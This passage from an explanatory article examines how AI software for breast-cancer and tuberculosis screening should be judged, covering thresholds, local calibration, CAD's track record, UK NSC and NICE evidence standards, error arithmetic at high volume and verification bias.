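The same software could produce every figure in the table at different thresholds. A manager could quickly increase the saving in readings by moving the threshold, but more women with cancer would then be in the group with fewer readers. By this arithmetic, MASAI's 44% means that about 88 women in 100 had one reader instead of two.

In the Nigerian TB camps, the number of laboratory tests one system could save depended on its threshold. Compared with testing everyone who gave sputum, a threshold of 0.30 would have saved 28% of the tests. A threshold of 0.50 would have saved 58% but missed five more cases. Both figures are accurate, but neither means much without the number of missed cases.

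A Swedish study examined 429 interval breast cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. The researchers estimated that AI could have reduced the interval cancer rate by 19.3% with the threshold set to recall 10% of women, and by 11.2% with a 4% recall rate. The stricter setting would recall far fewer women but lose over 40% of the reduction.

AI can save a similar share of reads with different accuracy, depending on where it is used in the screening process. Elhakim's team simulated three arrangements on 249,402 past Danish screenings, as AuntMinnie reported. Replacing the first reader with AI saved 48.8% of reads, and replacing the second reader saved 48.7%. Cancer detection did not fall when AI replaced the first reader, but sensitivity fell by 1.5% when it replaced the second. In the third arrangement, AI alone decided the lowest-risk and highest-risk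 cases, and radiologists read the rest. This saved 49.7% of reads with no loss of detection, and the team judged it the best of the three.

### Checking the software locally

Supporters of the linked-evidence argument can accept all of this and reply that a programme should check the second premise itself, by testing the software on its own scans before use and monitoring it afterwards. One British programme shows why they recommend both. Its recall rate was 48.3% with the vendor's threshold and 13.0% after local calibration. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each version.

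Ciurescu and colleagues propose a permanent system of checks in place of a single test. A programme would:

- assemble a fixed set of its own past examinations, with cancers confirmed from a registry, and score every new version of the software on it before use
- watch the distribution of AI scores, which can reveal a change within weeks
- agree limits in advance for the rates of recall, detection and arbitration, and decide what to do when one is breached
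- treat any software update or change of equipment as a reason to validate again.

Screening programmes already monitor their radiologists and image quality in this way. The reviewers say that programmes are not yet expected to do the same for AI, and that published monitoring data others could learn from is lacking.

Small programmes would find the first check difficult. At five cancers per 1,000 women, a set of 20,000 examinations contains only 100 cancers. If the software flagged 73 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between about 64% and 82%, too wide a range to show that it matches the current readers. Pooling data from programmes with the same equipment would help.

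Local calibration also weakens the argument, because when a programme moves the threshold, the accuracy and workload figures from the published trial no longer describe the system it is running. Even a programme that adjusts its threshold for good reasons has to produce its own evidence of accuracy. Ciurescu and colleagues want a future trial in several regions to set one threshold centrally and record any local change as a departure from the protocol.

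Regulators are also looking more closely at what happens after a product goes on sale. European law places mammography AI in a high-risk class and requires makers to keep monitoring it. The FDA lets makers agree planned updates with it in advance, and about a tenth of the AI devices it cleared in 2025 had such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs. The agency has also asked for comments on ways to monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

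In October 2025 a maker of radiology AI petitioned the FDA to exempt certain products, including triage software, from part of the 510(k) process, the agency's review before sale, in return for added controls. In its comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology (ACR) suggested accreditation as a safeguard in addition to oversight of makers and devices. With less review before sale, hospitals would have to do more to prove that the products work.

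Monitoring reveals a jump in recalls, like the British one, within weeks. A rise in missed cancers takes longer to detect because the women concerned have been told their scans were clear. Ciurescu and colleagues recommend at least two years of registry follow-up to count these cancers.

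## The case for requiring evidence of patient outcomes

Researchers in the evidence-based screening tradition hold that a test helps only if acting on its result leaves people better off than they would have been without it. Supporters of the linked-evidence argument would infer that benefit from accuracy, but these researchers want to see it directly. They are cautious because screening starts with people who feel well, whereas a patient who comes to a clinic with a cough already has a problem to solve. Most people who are screened do not have the disease, so the programme can offer them little except reassurance, and it can harm them through false alarms, biopsies and needless treatment.

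### Wilson and Jungner's criteria

In *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, which WHO published in 1968, the British health official James Wilson and the Swedish clinical chemist Gunnar Jungner listed ten conditions for a screening programme:

- The disease is an important health problem.
- Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
- Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
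- The disease has a recognisable latent or early stage.
- A suitable test exists.
- The population finds the test acceptable.
- Researchers understand how the disease develops from its latent stage.
- Doctors agree on whom to treat as a patient.
- The cost of finding and treating cases is in proportion to spending on medical care as a whole.
- Case-finding is a continuing process and not a one-off project.

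Faster reading can help with the cost condition but doesn't affect most of the others. The Delhi TB project did well on treatment, since most of its confirmed patients received it. But a camp that visits a village only once would fail the last condition, however many scans the team took that day.

Unlike Wilson and Jungner, the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises ministers in the four UK countries, now normally asks for a randomised trial. Cancer Research UK's *How are cancer screening programmes decided in the UK?* (2025) describes how the committee considers the disease, the test, the treatment and the practical delivery of a programme, then consults the public on a draft recommendation. The aim of cancer screening is to reduce future cancer deaths, according to the UK NSC's *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025), so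 the committee wants evidence of fewer deaths before it recommends a programme. Getting that evidence typically takes a large randomised trial.

### Six levels of evidence for imaging

Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury gave radiology a more detailed scale in *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging* (1991). A good result at one level usually depends on good results at the levels below it, but does not guarantee good results at the levels above.

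| Level | Question | Example from AI screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Does the equipment produce a good image reliably? | Exposures per battery charge in Vietnam |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does the reading separate people with the disease from people without it? | Sensitivity and specificity in the Bangladeshi eye clinic |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change what the clinician believes? | A radiologist changes "normal" to "suspicious" after seeing an AI mark |
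| 4. Therapeutic | Does it change the treatment? | Treatments scheduled per day in the eye clinic |
| 5. Patient outcome | Do patients live longer or better? | Deaths from breast cancer |
| 6. Societal | Is the benefit worth the cost to society? | Cost per death prevented |

A scans-per-day figure belongs at level 1, although it describes the pace of the work rather than the quality of the image. It can also matter at level 6, because cheaper scans lower the cost of a programme, but that cost must then be divided by a benefit, which comes from level 5. In the eye clinic, more visits per hour led to no more treatments, so a gain at one level may not produce a gain at another.

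### Why finding more disease can mislead

Three biases can make screening look effective even if it saves nobody. They arise when a study compares how long patients survive after screening finds their disease with how long others survive after symptoms reveal it.

Lead-time bias arises because screening makes diagnosis earlier. Suppose a woman's cancer would be diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and kill her three years later, at 70. If a scan finds it at 63 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 70, but seven years after diagnosis. In a group of women like her, five-year survival would rise from 0% to 100% even though none of them lived longer.

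Length bias arises because slow-growing disease stays detectable for longer, so a scan is more likely to catch it. Suppose 100 fast cancers and 100 slow ones become detectable each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four. On any given day, scans could find 100 fast cancers and 400 slow ones. If fast cancers kill 60% of patients and slow ones 10%, then 35% of patients diagnosed through symptoms die, compared with 20% of those diagnosed by scans, simply because scans find a larger share of slow cancers.

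Overdiagnosis adds people who were never in danger to the number diagnosed. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 people a year through symptoms and 20 of them die, a survival rate of 80%. Screening then finds the same 100 and another 100 whose tumours would have stayed harmless. Twenty people still die, but survival is now 90%, and 100 people have had treatment they did not need.

South Korean hospitals and clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of the neck alongside the national cancer screening programme. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) reported in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate, while the death rate from the disease had barely changed. Most of the patients diagnosed had surgery. Judged by the number of scans or cancers found, the screening would have looked very successful despite the nearly unchanged death rate.

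Researchers can avoid all three biases by randomly assigning people to screening or no screening and then counting deaths in each whole group from the day of assignment. The timing and number of diagnoses then do not affect the comparison.

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) shows why screening trials should count deaths as well as early cancers. The trial enrolled about 200,000 postmenopausal women between 2001 and 2005. A quarter had yearly blood tests, followed by ultrasound if the results looked suspicious, a quarter had yearly ultrasound, and half had no screening. Menon and colleagues published the final death figures in *The Lancet* in 2021. Women in the blood-test group had 47% more cancers at stage I, the earliest stage, than unscreened women, and 25% fewer at stage IV, the most advanced. But 5.8 women per 1,000 in that group died of the disease, compared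 with 6.1 per 1,000 without screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the trial had measured only cancer stage, ovarian screening would probably have looked successful.

### Computer-aided detection in US mammography

People who want outcome evidence for AI often point to computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of software for mammograms. It looked for features that engineers had chosen, such as specks of calcium, and marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to accept or dismiss. An average screening mammogram could have up to four marks, nearly all of them false.

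The FDA approved CAD in 1998 after promising studies on test sets of mammograms. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) recounts that in 2001 Congress required Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to pay for CAD. Medicare raised the payment in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, but by 2008 they used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

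Donald Berry, a statistician at MD Anderson Cancer Center, gave several reasons for this growth. Makers built CAD into digital mammography machines, and Medicare paid $16.50 for each use in 2008. He wrote that radiologists also found the marks comforting and could point to them in a malpractice suit.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of CAD in ordinary practice, covering 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD during that time, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it found.

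The paper drew criticism, which AuntMinnie covered in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, and it did have weaknesses. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so the rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% could have been a real gain or chance. Fenton later acknowledged that the facilities were few and still new to the technology.

Other evidence favoured CAD. In 2008 Gromet compared ways of reading 231,221 mammograms and found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British randomised trial of 31,057 women, found that one reader with CAD detected 87.2% of the cancers and two readers detected 87.7%, while recalls were slightly higher with CAD (3.9%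 against 3.4%). On those results CAD could have halved the reading work in Britain. American radiologists mostly read alone, so CAD added a step to their work instead of replacing a second reader.

Fenton's team repeated the analysis on a larger scale in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), which covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states. Of these facilities, 25 adopted CAD. This time the team also checked whether CAD detected invasive cancers earlier, and it did not. Yee reports that 58% of invasive cancers were at stage I after the facilities adopted CAD, compared with 60% before, and that the average tumour measured 19.4 mm, compared with 18.6 mm before. Fewer cancers were detected after adoption, but MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) gives an adjusted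 odds ratio of 1.01 for detection, so the software itself probably made no difference to detection.

The 2011 data came from film that staff had to digitise before CAD could analyse it, so the results might not apply to digital mammograms. Connie Lehman and colleagues (2015) addressed this objection by comparing 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, it was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, although the team advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup.

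The table compares the three studies and separates invasive cancer from ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread.

| | 2007 study, before and after CAD | 2011 study, before and after CAD | 2015 study, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the study | 222,135 | 684,956 | 323,973 |
| Recall rate | 10.1% and 13.2% | 8.4% and 8.9% | 9.1% and 8.7% |
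| Specificity | 90.2% and 87.2% | 91.9% and 91.4% | 91.4% and 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.2 and 4.2 | 3.6 and 3.2 | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers per 1,000 | 3.0 and 2.6 | 2.8 and 2.3 | 3.0 and 2.9 |
| DCIS per 1,000 | 1.2 and 1.6 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 1.2 |

The recall and specificity figures for 2011 come from NEJM Clinician. The large rise in recalls in the 2007 study shrank in the later studies, so the critics were partly right about recalls. None of the three studies found an increase in invasive cancer detection. DCIS detection rose in all three, but only the 2015 rise was clearly larger than chance. The ASCO Post reported that Fenton and colleagues, in a separate study of Medicare patients, warned that many DCIS lesions may be overdiagnosed, especially in older women.

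By 2015 computer-aided detection (CAD) cost the US more than $400 million a year. In a comment for MDedge's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy*, Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare coverage of CAD. He also wanted society to wait for large studies showing that new medical technologies worked in practice before investing broadly in them.

All three US studies were observational, so differences between facilities, radiologists or patients may explain part of the results. None of them counted deaths. CAD failed at level 2, when researchers measured the accuracy of radiologists using it in ordinary clinics, so people who want accuracy shown first can also cite it as support. The CAD evidence supports testing the software and its human readers together in routine work more clearly than it supports requiring a mortality trial for every product.

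### Three replies

Supporters of AI reply that today's systems are much better than CAD. The systems learn what to look for from large sets of labelled images instead of relying on features that engineers chose, Ciurescu and colleagues explain. The evidence for them is also stronger, including the MASAI trial, in which AI-supported reading was more sensitive than double reading and had the same specificity, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

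This is a good answer to the claim that AI will simply repeat CAD's poor accuracy. It is a weaker answer to *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, in which Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues that the profession also failed in how it evaluated, deployed and read alongside CAD. Better accuracy also can't rule out overdiagnosis, since a more sensitive reader could find more harmless tumours as well as more dangerous ones.

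A stronger objection is that software changes faster than trials can finish. Webb, Berg and colleagues, in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, write that trials lasting decades create considerable barriers to new tests. UKCTOCS took about 20 years from its first participant to its final death figures.

The size of the trial is an even greater obstacle. Suppose that five in every 1,000 screened women would die of breast cancer within ten years, and that AI reading would prevent one in 20 of those deaths. A trial would need about 1.2 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance. If AI prevented one death in ten, the trial would still need about 300,000 in each. Trials comparing screening with no screening can be far smaller because the expected effect is larger. Requiring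 mortality evidence before changing who reads the scan would often amount to banning the change.

Webb and colleagues discuss measuring surrogate endpoints, which are earlier results such as the number of advanced cancers, instead of deaths. A surrogate is safe to use only if a change in it reliably predicts a change in deaths, and the stage results in the UKCTOCS trial did not do so.

Delay can also harm patients. If AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, a programme screening a million women a year would miss 3,000 of those cancers during a three-year wait. The number of lives lost would depend on how many of the cancers were dangerous, which researchers do not yet know. Adopting a technology too early can waste money, as happened during the years of paying for CAD. A randomised rollout reduces both risks, because many women get the new method while researchers learn whether it works.

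### What the UK National Screening Committee asks for

The UK NSC treats AI reading as a possible change to an existing programme. Its *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) says that any significant change could alter the balance of benefit and harm. The committee gives the example of AI detecting cancers that would never have harmed the woman, leading to anxiety and unnecessary treatment. It judged then that the evidence on accuracy still needed to improve. In May 2023 it invited researchers to lead a prospective evaluation (UK National Screening Committee, 2023).

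A large trial called EDITH is now due to test AI within the NHS programme. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with enrolment planned from May 2026 to November 2028. The researchers assign clinic days at random to one of three arms:

- two human readers, as now
- one human reader, with AI as the second
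- AI first, followed by one human reader for low-risk mammograms and two for high-risk ones.

About two-thirds of the women will therefore have AI-assisted reading, and at least one person will still look at every image. The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers count one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, and will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000.

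On Fryback and Thornbury's scale, these are mostly level 2 outcomes. But the researchers also plan to record the size, type and grade of the cancers, the interval cancers, and the number of cancers found at the next screening round. That last count helps detect overdiagnosis. If AI finds one extra dangerous cancer per 1,000 women early, there should be about one fewer to find later. If the total stays higher in the AI arms for years, some of the extra cancers may never have needed to be found. The final analysis requires a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up, which the last women to join cannot complete before late 2031.

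The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* has since reported results from a prospective study that help to fill several of the gaps the committee identified. It adds that further research must measure the full benefits and any harms.

In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee and researchers at the University of Warwick published statements on how to judge new screening methods (LabMedica, *Position statements outline evidence standards for multi cancer detection tests*, 2026). In the *UK National Screening Committee position statement on surrogate outcomes in cancer* trials, the committee sets out its approach to results that are available before data on deaths. It still weighs reductions in deaths and illness against harms, and considers fairness, feasibility and cost.

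### What NICE asks for

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, has issued guidance on AI software used alongside a clinician to read chest X-rays of adults whom a family doctor has referred with suspected lung cancer. NICE lists 13 products, including qXR, and says all of them need more research. Hospitals can get access to them only through companies, research or non-core NHS funding.

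According to NICE, the committee behind the guidance had 11 studies, all retrospective, and only one involved patients referred for an X-ray from primary care. Some researchers had left out poor-quality images or very small nodules. NICE also found it unclear whether moving some X-rays up the queue would shorten the time to diagnosis and treatment. It last reviewed the guidance in February 2025. A £21 million government fund announced in 2023 is paying for AI in hospitals, and NICE expects evaluations of that use to help answer its questions.

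NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* (2023) calls for researchers to measure the time from X-ray to report, because a quicker report may lead to a quicker CT scan and diagnosis. It also calls for them to measure the times to CT scan and diagnosis.

NICE sometimes lets the NHS use AI while evidence is still being gathered. According to Healthcare Management's *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI*, it allows four products that help clinicians spot broken bones on X-rays to be used for two years on this basis, provided they have regulatory approval. A missed fracture carries different risks from a missed lung cancer, because the fracture usually keeps hurting and brings the patient back, while the cancer can grow unnoticed for months.

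NICE usually recommends conditional access. In *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues reviewed the institute's work up to 2026, including apps and treatment software as well as imaging. In 23 of 27 published evaluations, NICE recommended early or routine access to at least some of the products. The most common essential gap, in 15 evaluations, was evidence of effectiveness, because studies lacked a comparison with standard care or were too short.

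The price the NHS should pay for AI also depends on patient outcomes. *Cost-effectiveness and pricing of AI technology for reading mammograms* (2026) models the English breast screening programme and estimates that the highest worthwhile price ranges from £1.37 at lower assumed performance to £162.61 at higher performance. In the model, highly sensitive AI was not cost-effective if it found more cancers without reducing interval cancers.

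## How false alarms and missed cases grow with volume

A programme that scans twice as many people should expect twice as many errors, as long as its accuracy and the share of people with the disease stay the same. If N is the number of scans a day and p is the prevalence, the expected errors per day are:

- false positives = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)
- false negatives = N × p × (1 − sensitivity)

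False positives are false alarms, and false negatives are missed cases. N × (1 − p) is the number of people scanned who don't have the disease, and N × p is the number who do. The last factor in each formula is the share of that group that the test gets wrong.

Errors increase in proportion to the number of scans, even though the error rate stays the same. The number of cases found grows in the same proportion, so a programme can report record detections and record false alarms in the same year without any change in its test.

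In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. In one study, the software read 1,309,443 X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates with 96.2% sensitivity and 72.5% specificity. By the reviewers' calculation, it passed 749 abnormal X-rays as normal and flagged 354,308 normal ones. At a Singapore hospital, the rates were similar (97.6% and 69.1%), with 299 missed cases and 2,542 false alarms among 20,944 X-rays. The hospital had far more misses per 1,000 X-rays because 61% of its X-rays were abnormal, compared with 1.5% at the visa centres.

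### DeepCxR at 150 scans a day

DeepCxR, the software that health workers use in Telangana, is an Indian government product. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) developed it with the Department of Health Research and the Institute for Plasma Research, according to ICMR's *About AI4CXR*. In September 2026 Raval, Parmar and colleagues, who had earlier assessed qXR and Genki, published *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray (DeepCxR) for pulmonary tuberculosis screening*. They modelled 1,000 people screened at health facilities, 15% of whom had TB. DeepCxR had 85.9% sensitivity and 62.6% specificity, compared with 87.0% and 89.0% for radiologists. It raised 318 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' 94, and missed 1.7 more cases.

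The table converts these results to one X-ray unit that takes 150 scans a day. It then repeats the calculation at 1% prevalence, assuming accuracy stays the same.

| Per 150 scans | DeepCxR | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **15% prevalence** | | |
| False alarms | 48 | 14 |
| Missed cases | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Share of flagged people who have TB | 29% | 58% |
| **1% prevalence** | | |
| False alarms | 56 | 16 |
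| Missed cases | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of flagged people who have TB | 2% | 7% |

At 1% prevalence, the unit would miss about one person with TB every five days, whether software or radiologists read the films. The two differ almost entirely in how many false alarms they raise. A prevalence of 1% is realistic for a camp. *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* notes that health bodies have proposed screening whole populations where at least 0.5% of people have TB.

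Screening with DeepCxR cost 248 rupees per person, compared with 299 for radiologists. But DeepCxR sent 223 more people per 1,000 for a confirmatory test, so it saved about 230 rupees, or less than $3, for each extra test. If the screening costs leave out confirmatory tests, the saving would disappear wherever a test costs more than that.

The comparison also depends heavily on the radiologists' specificity. In their earlier study, Raval and colleagues put it at 49.6%. At that rate, radiologists would have raised 428 false alarms in the same 1,000 people, more than DeepCxR. The DeepCxR accuracy figures come from unpublished ICMR data, so outsiders cannot yet check them.

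### Does accuracy stay the same at a lower prevalence?

The 1% rows probably show too many false alarms for a village camp. In them, the software flags 38% of the people screened, whereas a different system in Delhi flagged 11%. People who come to a clinic with a cough often have another lung disease that looks like TB on an X-ray. Most people at a camp have clear lungs, which are easier to read correctly.

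In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) tested qXR on 52,835 people in Uganda, whether or not they had symptoms. At the maker's suggested threshold of 0.5, qXR had a specificity of 94.8%. At 1% prevalence, that would mean about eight false alarms in 150 scans.

Sensitivity can fall in the same setting, because screening finds people whose disease is less visible. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in rural South Africa in which almost 80% of people with confirmed TB had no symptoms. Expert radiologists had read the X-rays of 19 of the 99 confirmed cases as normal. The paper also reports a South African comparison in which qXR's specificity, at one threshold, was 87.3% in people who had never had TB and 37.3% in people who had, because old scars look like active disease.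 At 1% prevalence, 150 scans would produce about 19 false alarms in the first group and 93 in the second. A camp in a district with many former patients could therefore do much worse than the Ugandan figure suggests.

### Recalls in a California mammography cohort

A threshold that looks good on sensitivity can produce a very large number of recalls. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran a commercial system, Transpara, on 26,693 digital mammograms taken between 2010 and 2019, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025). They used a state cancer registry to find the women diagnosed within a year. The software sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk, so the researchers calculated its accuracy twice, with and without the intermediate group counted as positive. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation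 leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* gives the results:

| | Radiologists | AI, elevated risk only | AI, intermediate and elevated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | 58.6% |
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |

With the intermediate group counted as positive, the AI found more cancers than the radiologists did, but it would have recalled 346 more women in every 1,000. If five women in 1,000 had cancer, that would mean about 1,300 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The older detection software that Fenton's team studied in 2007 led to 157 recalls for each extra cancer.

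*Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false positives in the elevated group and 7,365 in the intermediate group. Some of these may not have been errors because, as in the Western Australian study, women flagged only by the software did not have a biopsy at the time.

The researchers emphasised the software's negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who do not have cancer. It was 99.8% or 99.9%, about the same as the radiologists'. Like the share of correct results, this measure is not very informative when the disease is rare. If five in 1,000 women have cancer, a system that cleared everybody would score 99.5%.

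The researchers applied the software to old mammograms, so no woman was recalled because of it. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* that radiologists at Johns Hopkins recalled 17.9% of the women in the intermediate group when they used a later version of Transpara in daily work. Their overall recall rate was 12.8% with the software and 12.3% before it, a difference that could be due to chance.

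The software put 61.3% of the Johns Hopkins women in the low-risk group. Radiologists recalled 8.5% of them and found eight cancers. If the software had cleared those women without a radiologist, about 1,280 of them would have avoided a recall, but eight cancers would have gone undetected at that screen.

### What each error costs

The burden of a false alarm depends on what the programme does next. Where software only sorts X-rays for a radiologist, a false alarm takes up the radiologist's time. In a TB camp, the burden is mainly the sputum test and the worry while waiting for the result.

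In breast screening, a recall sometimes leads to a biopsy, which is unpleasant and takes up the time of both the woman and clinic staff. In the 2007 study of detection software, there was about one extra biopsy for every ten extra recalls. At that ratio, the 346 extra recalls per 1,000 women in the California calculation would lead to about 33 more biopsies. The recalled women would also have to wait to learn whether they had cancer.

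A missed case delays the patient's treatment, and someone with TB may infect other people in the meantime. The harm from a missed breast cancer depends partly on when the next screen is. Hall reports that the cancers Transpara missed were usually smaller, and the UCLA researchers argued that radiologists could probably trust a low-risk result in a yearly programme. British women are screened every three years, so a missed tumour has three times as long to grow before the next one.

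Choosing a threshold implicitly sets how much a program will spend to avoid a missed case. Johnson, Isooba and colleagues (2026), in *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis*, calculated the costs of a Ugandan project that X-rayed 90,668 people, at an average of 47 a day per site. The X-ray stage cost $4.41 per person, and collecting and testing a sputum sample cost about $18 more. Lowering the qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cost $1,329 for each additional case found, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 cost $2,816. A manager who stops at 0.3 has in effect decided that finding the remaining cases is not worth $2,816 each, or that the money would find more people elsewhere.

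### One model on many units

If India's 500 or so handheld X-ray units each took 150 scans a day at 1% prevalence, DeepCxR's sensitivity would imply about 106 missed cases a day across the country, compared with about 98 at the radiologists' sensitivity. One model on every unit would tend to miss the same kind of patient everywhere, while hundreds of radiologists have different weaknesses, so their mistakes would be spread across different kinds of patients.

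A second screen catches fewer missed cases if it repeats the errors of the first. Suppose 1,000 people with TB are each screened twice, with 85.9% sensitivity each time. If the errors are independent, the first reading misses 141 people and the second misses 20 of those. If the same model reads the same image again, it misses the same 141. A new X-ray taken months later would help, because the disease may have become more visible.

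"Algorithmic monoculture" means reliance on one shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by sharing an algorithm, even one more accurate than any of them alone. Their examples were hiring and lending, where several firms judge the same applicants. The result does not carry over directly to screening, because most people have only one screening at a time. It applies in part to double reading, where a second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first.

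Here is an example of a repeated error from mammography. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. With a single threshold, it flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens machine and 5.0% of those from a Philips machine. It missed 16 cancers that radiologists had found, 12 of them on Philips images, which made up only a quarter of all the images. Using a separate threshold for each machine raised sensitivity on the Philips images from 65.7% to 77.1%, still well below the sensitivity on the other two machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines.

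Changes over time can also affect every site at once. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from about 2016. In the first weeks of live use in 2023, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had to reset the threshold at both services.

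A software update can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues report that a new version of the TB software Lunit generally gave higher scores, so its specificity at the old threshold fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. At 150 scans a day and 1% prevalence, that would raise false alarms from about 80 to 114 a day on every unit that installed the update. A shared fault is at least quick to repair, since one new threshold can correct hundreds of units.

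Vasilev and colleagues discuss a proposal to have two independent AI products read each image, with the patient referred if either flags it. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors. With the average accuracy in their review (97.8% sensitivity and 94.8% specificity), two products with unrelated errors would both miss about one abnormal X-ray in 2,000. False alarms would nearly double, from 5.2% to 10.1% of normal X-rays. But the products' errors may be related, especially if their makers built them on the same pre-trained network. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) measures how often models with shared components fail on the same cases, using software that outlines structures in medical images. A programme that adds a second product as a safeguard should first check that the two miss different patients.

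### Missed cases that nobody counts

A negative sputum test or biopsy reveals a false alarm, but a missed case goes unrecorded if the person is sent home untested. Suppose a camp screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have TB, and the software flags eight of the ten. If staff test only the people it flags, as in Delhi, they will record eight cases found and none missed. The software's sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 80%, an error researchers call verification bias.

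Sung and colleagues did not ask for sputum from the 83% of people who scored below 0.1, so they had to assume how many of them had TB. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR's sensitivity was 79.1% if one in 1,000 of them had TB and 65.6% if three in 1,000 did. Both figures are consistent with all the test results the project collected.

Chen and colleagues give an example from Lesotho, where different ways of handling untested people changed estimated TB prevalence from 0.83% to 2.72%. Some missed patients have no symptoms and a normal X-ray, so neither a health worker's questions nor the software would identify them. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* estimates that these patients made up 13% of true TB cases in a South African study.

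In breast screening, cancers missed at one screen appear years later, so the measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers wait. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 British women for 39 months. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers found at the original screen, but 54.1% when they added those diagnosed between screens or at the next one. The first human reader's sensitivity on the wider count was 43.7%. Some of the later cancers were probably too small to see at the first screen or had not yet formed, so not all of them were missed.

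Testing a random sample of the people the software clears would largely solve the problem for TB. The sample must be large because cases among cleared people are rare. Among 1,000 low-scoring people in Uganda, testing would find about one case under one assumption and three under the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 5,000, it would find about five or 15, which is usually enough to tell the assumptions apart. At $18 each, 5,000 tests would cost about $90,000, or roughly 14% of the $664,000 that Johnson and colleagues estimated for screening and testing in their project. Testing specimens in pools would reduce the cost, since almost every pool would be negative.

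### When a false alarm is cheap

Supporters of high-volume screening reply that a false alarm matters little if the next test is cheap and safe, and for TB they have good evidence. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* reports that, in several studies, AI triage cut the number of molecular tests by more than 60% while keeping sensitivity above 90%. These studies compare AI triage with testing everyone, so the people it wrongly flags would have had the test anyway.

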